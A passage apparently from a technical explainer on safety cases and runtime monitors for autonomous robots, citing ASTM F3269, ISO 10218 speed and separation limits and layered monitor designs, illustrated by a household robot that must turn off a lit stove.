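Developers of autonomous systems usually need a regulator's approval. They support their case for approval with a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence for safety and the assumptions behind it. According to Fisher and colleagues, the approval is valid only while those assumptions hold. Assumption monitors can detect when the robot has left the approved conditions, so they are useful for certification as well as control.

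ASTM, a standards body, covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. Hobbs and colleagues cite it for an approach in which most of the verification effort goes into the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. This offers a route to approval for a main controller that can't meet existing certification standards. The approach still requires proof, and a developer would have to decide which dangers the monitor should detect.

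For industrial robots, Fisher and colleagues cite the limits in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 on how close to people a robot may work and how fast it may move. Developers estimate beforehand whether a robot will respect these limits, and a monitor can check that it does during operation. Fisher's group built such a monitor for a simulated manufacturing competition.

Limits of this kind apply to the robot's position and speed at each moment. On evening B, the robot could satisfy all of these limits by walking slowly to the porch and keeping well away from everyone, while the burner stayed lit. To rule this out, a developer has to derive the stove rule from a hazard analysis and add it to the safety case.

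Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft design with a separate monitor and backup at each of four levels. The lowest level keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks guidance commands, the third checks the route, and the highest checks that the assignment of tasks is safe. In a robot controller arranged this way, the stove monitor would belong at the highest level, with the collision checks below it.

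The safety case would also have to list what the stove monitor depends on, such as the flame sensor's error rate and how long stove_off takes. If the household replaced its gas stove with an induction hob, those figures would no longer apply. The developer would need new evidence to keep the approval valid, even if the new hob were safer.
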